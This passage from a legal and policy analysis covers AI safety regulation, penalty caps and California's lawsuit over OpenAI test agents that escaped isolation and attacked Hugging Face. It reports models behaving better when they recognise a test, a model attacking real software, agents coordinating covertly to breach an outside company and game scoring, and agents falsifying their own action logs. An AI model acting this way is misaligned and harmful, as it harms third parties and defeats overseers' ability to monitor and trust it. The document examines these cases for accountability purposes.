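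Other experiments suggest that the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold more widely, an obvious test could make Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it is.

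In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A model can therefore fail a test partly because it has misunderstood what the testers want.

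Passing a safety test can become much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model learns to recognise the test. Suppose a safe model passes 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. The safe model is then about ten times as likely to pass. If the dangerous model learns to recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, the safe model is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass, so a pass provides almost no evidence of safety. A failure is still strong evidence of danger, because the dangerous model fails 20% of the time and the safe one only 1%.

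This supports AISI researchers' recommendation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. The recommendation followed a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In later experiments, it frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason to check whether the model misunderstood the test before treating its behavior as evidence.

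A regulator should therefore be wary when a developer claims, based on test results alone, that a mitigation has halved a risk. It could ask how the model behaves in real use, and whether the developer has compared that behaviour with the test results, as OpenAI has started to do. But monitoring real use has problems too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

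### Penalties against the scale of harm

The RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.1% of the $1 billion damage threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk. The cap for later violations is $3 million, or 0.3% of the threshold. Neither cap rises with the number of people hurt.

If New York could penalise a developer only after a catastrophe, the caps on penalties would deter almost nothing. The filter that cuts the yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1% spares the public $1 million a year in expected harm. It would spare the developer only $1,000 a year in expected penalties, which is a 0.1% chance of paying $1 million. A company that cared only about penalties would spend at most $1,000 a year on the filter.

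The Act does better than this because the Attorney General can penalise a broken promise before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer's framework promises the $600,000 filter, and the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught if it leaves the filter out. The expected first penalty is at most $500,000, so leaving out the filter is still slightly cheaper. Once the $3 million cap applies, the expected penalty rises to as much as $1.5 million, and installing the filter becomes cheaper. The chance of detection therefore matters about as much as the cap.

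Low penalty caps are easier to defend for minor violations, since the penalty for a late report should be smaller than the penalty for a disaster. Developers also have reputations to protect and could face negligence suits after a catastrophe. But victims can't sue under the RAISE Act, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue might also be unable to pay damages for $1 billion of harm.

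California's cap is also $1 million per violation, and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* has no higher amount for repeat violations. A federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan would allow far larger penalties against a developer that defied an order restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Her office's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), which summarises the July 2026 version, puts the maximum at $10 million per violation per day. At that maximum, the penalty for a single violation would reach $1 billion in 100 days.

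### Judging how the developer decided

Since nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well, a regulator could focus on how carefully the developer made its decision. An investigator can check whether the developer listed the foreseeable misuses of its model, ran the tests it had planned, listened to employees who objected, and recorded why it rejected a mitigation. A court would not have to decide whether the probability was 0.002% or 2%. The judgment would also depend less on luck, since a careless developer may go years without an accident.

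The formula can still be useful. A regulator could ask a developer to write down its estimates of the probability, the harm and the cost before releasing a model. If the developer rejected a $600,000 filter even though its figures matched the middle row of the table, the filter would have been worthwhile by its own estimates. The state could rely on those figures much as it relied on the audit of Boston Children's Health Physicians. Developers would have a reason to write down low probabilities, so the regulator would also need to see how they arrived at them and whether any staff disagreed.

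The main objection is that a careful process can still approve an unsafe model. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if they investigate independently, but could still be 10% if they rely on the same test and the model has recognised that test. The developer's records would contain three approvals in either case.

Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents shows that a serious search can miss relevant evidence. The company's partner had built tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but later discovered that the search had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million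 transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Although this was a review of past tests, a decision to release a model can also depend on whether the developer has collected all the relevant evidence.

The Sedona test avoids part of this problem because it is based on the outcomes that a company should have expected from its safeguards. An excellent plan does not excuse a company that carried it out badly if doing it properly would have been worth the cost. But a developer that had no reasonable way of knowing about a flaw would escape blame, even if the flaw killed people. That may be fair when a court is deciding whether to impose a penalty, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

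A regulator could combine the two approaches by starting with the cost of the mitigation. In the table's example, a filter costing less than $10,000 a year would be worth having on every estimate, so a developer without one would have no good excuse, however careful its deliberations. A filter costing more than $10 million a year would not be worth having on any estimate. Between those figures, whether the filter is worth having depends on a probability that nobody can prove, so the regulator would have to judge the developer mainly on the quality of its reasoning.

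## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit is the closest real parallel to New York's data security cases, but it is at a much earlier stage. New York settled with EyeMed 19 months after the intrusion, having completed its investigation. California sued about four months after the attack and made its allegations on "information and belief", so they deserve less weight than the findings in a settlement.

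### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. It had meant to keep the AI agents in the test isolated from each other and from the internet, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring software.

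The known damage was fairly limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

METR's investigation is good evidence of the scale of the attack, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. It could also redact non-public information, though the investigators reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond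 the redactions they noted.

### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it covers much of the same conduct as New York's section 349. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

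Neither law specifies what safeguards an AI developer needs. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta's summary of the California law: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." The word "proper" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable" is in the SHIELD Act.

The state's main allegations are that OpenAI:

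- puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them when it trains and experiments with models;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the testing environment;
- broke its own internal policies and misled customers and the public about its safeguards;
- has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

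California wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and the nuisance. According to Xinhua, it also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. As under section 349, the total depends on how a court counts violations. If both defendants are liable, the penalty would be $5,000 if the whole attack is one violation, $400,000 if there are 80 violations, and $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents committed one. Counting every person who relied on a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. If the court counts few violations, its orders would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

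OpenAI has so far responded through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. In a statement to Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), he said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions.

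Some evidence supports the claim that OpenAI is not alone. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. But *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that similar conduct by other companies would not be a full defense.

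### Foreseeability and earlier warnings

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI knew that its models could be dangerous hackers. In February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's own framework (Fortune, 2026). A company that tests hacking ability with some protections removed should expect that an agent might attack a real target.

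The word "entirely" goes too far, though. One of METR's investigators published a personal account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI could probably find other experts who had not expected it. That may not help the company much in court, because judges in negligence cases usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every detail of how it happened. California wouldn't have to show that anyone had predicted 700 agents cooperating.

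New York's best evidence of foreseeability was a dated warning, such as the audit of Boston Children's Health Physicians. California's closest equivalent is its allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack. Part of this allegation has outside support. Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI included "precursor activity" from June 26, about eleven days before the test began, in the scope of the investigation. This shows that something relevant happened beforehand, but not that anyone at OpenAI noticed it at the time.

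It therefore matters whether OpenAI's employees "ignored" the signs or "missed" them. If they saw the signs and carried on, the company would resemble Boston Children's Health Physicians, whose executives knew about an unencrypted archive. If nobody saw them, it would be more like Illuminate, which never looked at 44 suspicious events.

The dates of the 80 or more incidents matter for the same reason. If OpenAI knew about many of them before July, they would be strong evidence that it had been warned. If it found most of them later by searching old records, they would be better evidence of poor monitoring.

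### Controls and monitoring during tests

The allegation that OpenAI protects its public models better than its experimental ones is similar to New York's comparison between EyeMed's mailbox and its VPN. It has the same weakness as the comparison with an unfiltered model, since testers need to remove the restraints. But removing them makes the isolation and monitoring around the model more important, so it would be more useful to compare how OpenAI monitors its experimental agents with how it monitors agents that customers run.

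OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Zoetop similarly learned of its breach from its payment processor, and Perry Johnson from the hackers. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the agents' main message board to the evening of July 8 and the start of the attack to July 11. OpenAI therefore had more than two days to notice that supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message.

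People couldn't have read every transcript in that time, but OpenAI didn't need to understand all 70,000 messages to see that there shouldn't have been any. It is still unknown which monitoring systems were running and whether any produced an alert that nobody read. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active.

Another problem with the records is that in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. The intruder in the EyeMed breach hadn't written the company's logs, though the logs were too limited to show what the intruder had seen.

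A court would also have to decide what better safeguards could have achieved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI could cite that to argue that no reasonable precaution would have guaranteed containment. California could answer that better monitoring might still have stopped the attack sooner, and that a developer unable to contain a model can postpone the test. The burden of that safeguard would then include the delay.

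OpenAI has since announced more isolated testing environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring. These changes suggest that such measures were feasible, but not that the law required them in July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has also asked for a law requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation. California can use that request as evidence that monitoring is practical and worthwhile. OpenAI can reply that it would not have asked for the law if monitoring were already required.

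### What OpenAI told the public

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI did say this, the attack is strong evidence that the assurance was false, since a developer constantly overseeing an agent should notice it attacking another company for two and a half days. California still has to prove what OpenAI said, when, and which tests it meant, because a promise about products on the market would not necessarily cover research.

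The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. That resembles Zoetop's understated count of its victims, but Zoetop presented its figure as the total. If OpenAI described the 27 only as examples, or counted only incidents that affected outsiders, that number might not have been misleading.

California's allegation about internal policies resembles the evidence that EyeMed's employees broke the company's own ban on sharing logins, and it could be just as persuasive if the state shows which policy OpenAI broke and when. Bonta also signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging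 Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. A proven breach of that agreement would work rather like a broken assurance of discontinuance in New York, because the state could compare OpenAI's conduct with a specific promise.

The suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14 rest more on what the company told consumers than California's does. According to Boone, the states allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Florida had filed a similar case in June, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had built protections for children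 and would keep improving the model. The people injured in those cases were mostly users, who may have relied on the company's claims. Hugging Face was hurt by a test it had not agreed to join, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers, so California has more need to prove that the safeguards themselves were inadequate.

### What New York could bring

New York's Attorney General could make several of California's allegations under existing law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it would not cover the July attack, but it could apply to a similar incident after that.

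| California's allegation | Nearest New York law | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI misled the public | Section 349's ban on deception; the RAISE Act's rule on misleading statements | The RAISE Act covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework |
| OpenAI broke its own policies | The RAISE Act's duty to follow a published framework | A purely internal policy doesn't count |
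| OpenAI did not disclose every incident | The RAISE Act's duty to report critical safety incidents | Most losses of control would probably fall outside the definition |
| OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards | Section 349's ban on unfair practices | The state must show substantial injury, or that it was likely |

The claim of inadequate safeguards is the most important one for judging AI safety, and New York would have a reasonable chance of winning on it. Section 349's ban on unfair practices was already in force in July. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the harm by refusing to take part, and section 349 covers injuries to businesses that aren't the developer's customers. The attack came from OpenAI's own agents, so the company couldn't blame an outside criminal, as Wyndham could.

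Five datasets may be too little to count as substantial injury by themselves, although the state could add Hugging Face's response costs. The 80 incidents could help the state more, because repeated incidents would make future harm much easier to predict than a catastrophe that has never happened would be. How much they help depends on how many affected outsiders. If 75 of them ended inside OpenAI's own systems, they would show a serious control problem but much less injury to anyone else.

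The SHIELD Act would be of little use against OpenAI. Section 899-bb applies to whoever owns or licenses the private information, and OpenAI would not own or license customer data on Hugging Face. If the five datasets contained New Yorkers' private information, New York's Attorney General could ask whether Hugging Face's safeguards were reasonable, but would need another law to ask the same about OpenAI, whose agents broke in.

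The RAISE Act's rule on frameworks most closely matches SB 53, the California AI safety law that has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its commitments when it released the model with the "high" cybersecurity rating, according to Fortune. Bonta's complaint cites the two more general laws in its title instead of SB 53, which lets the state argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate even if the company followed its framework.

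New York would need a new duty to penalise careless testing without having to prove that a developer made a false statement, violated its framework or was likely to cause injury. Restoring the safeguards duty that lawmakers removed from the RAISE Act might not be enough, because that duty applied before a developer deployed a model, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in a test. It also covered only catastrophic harm. A new duty would have to apply during training and evaluation, and to much smaller harms, to cover an incident like July's.
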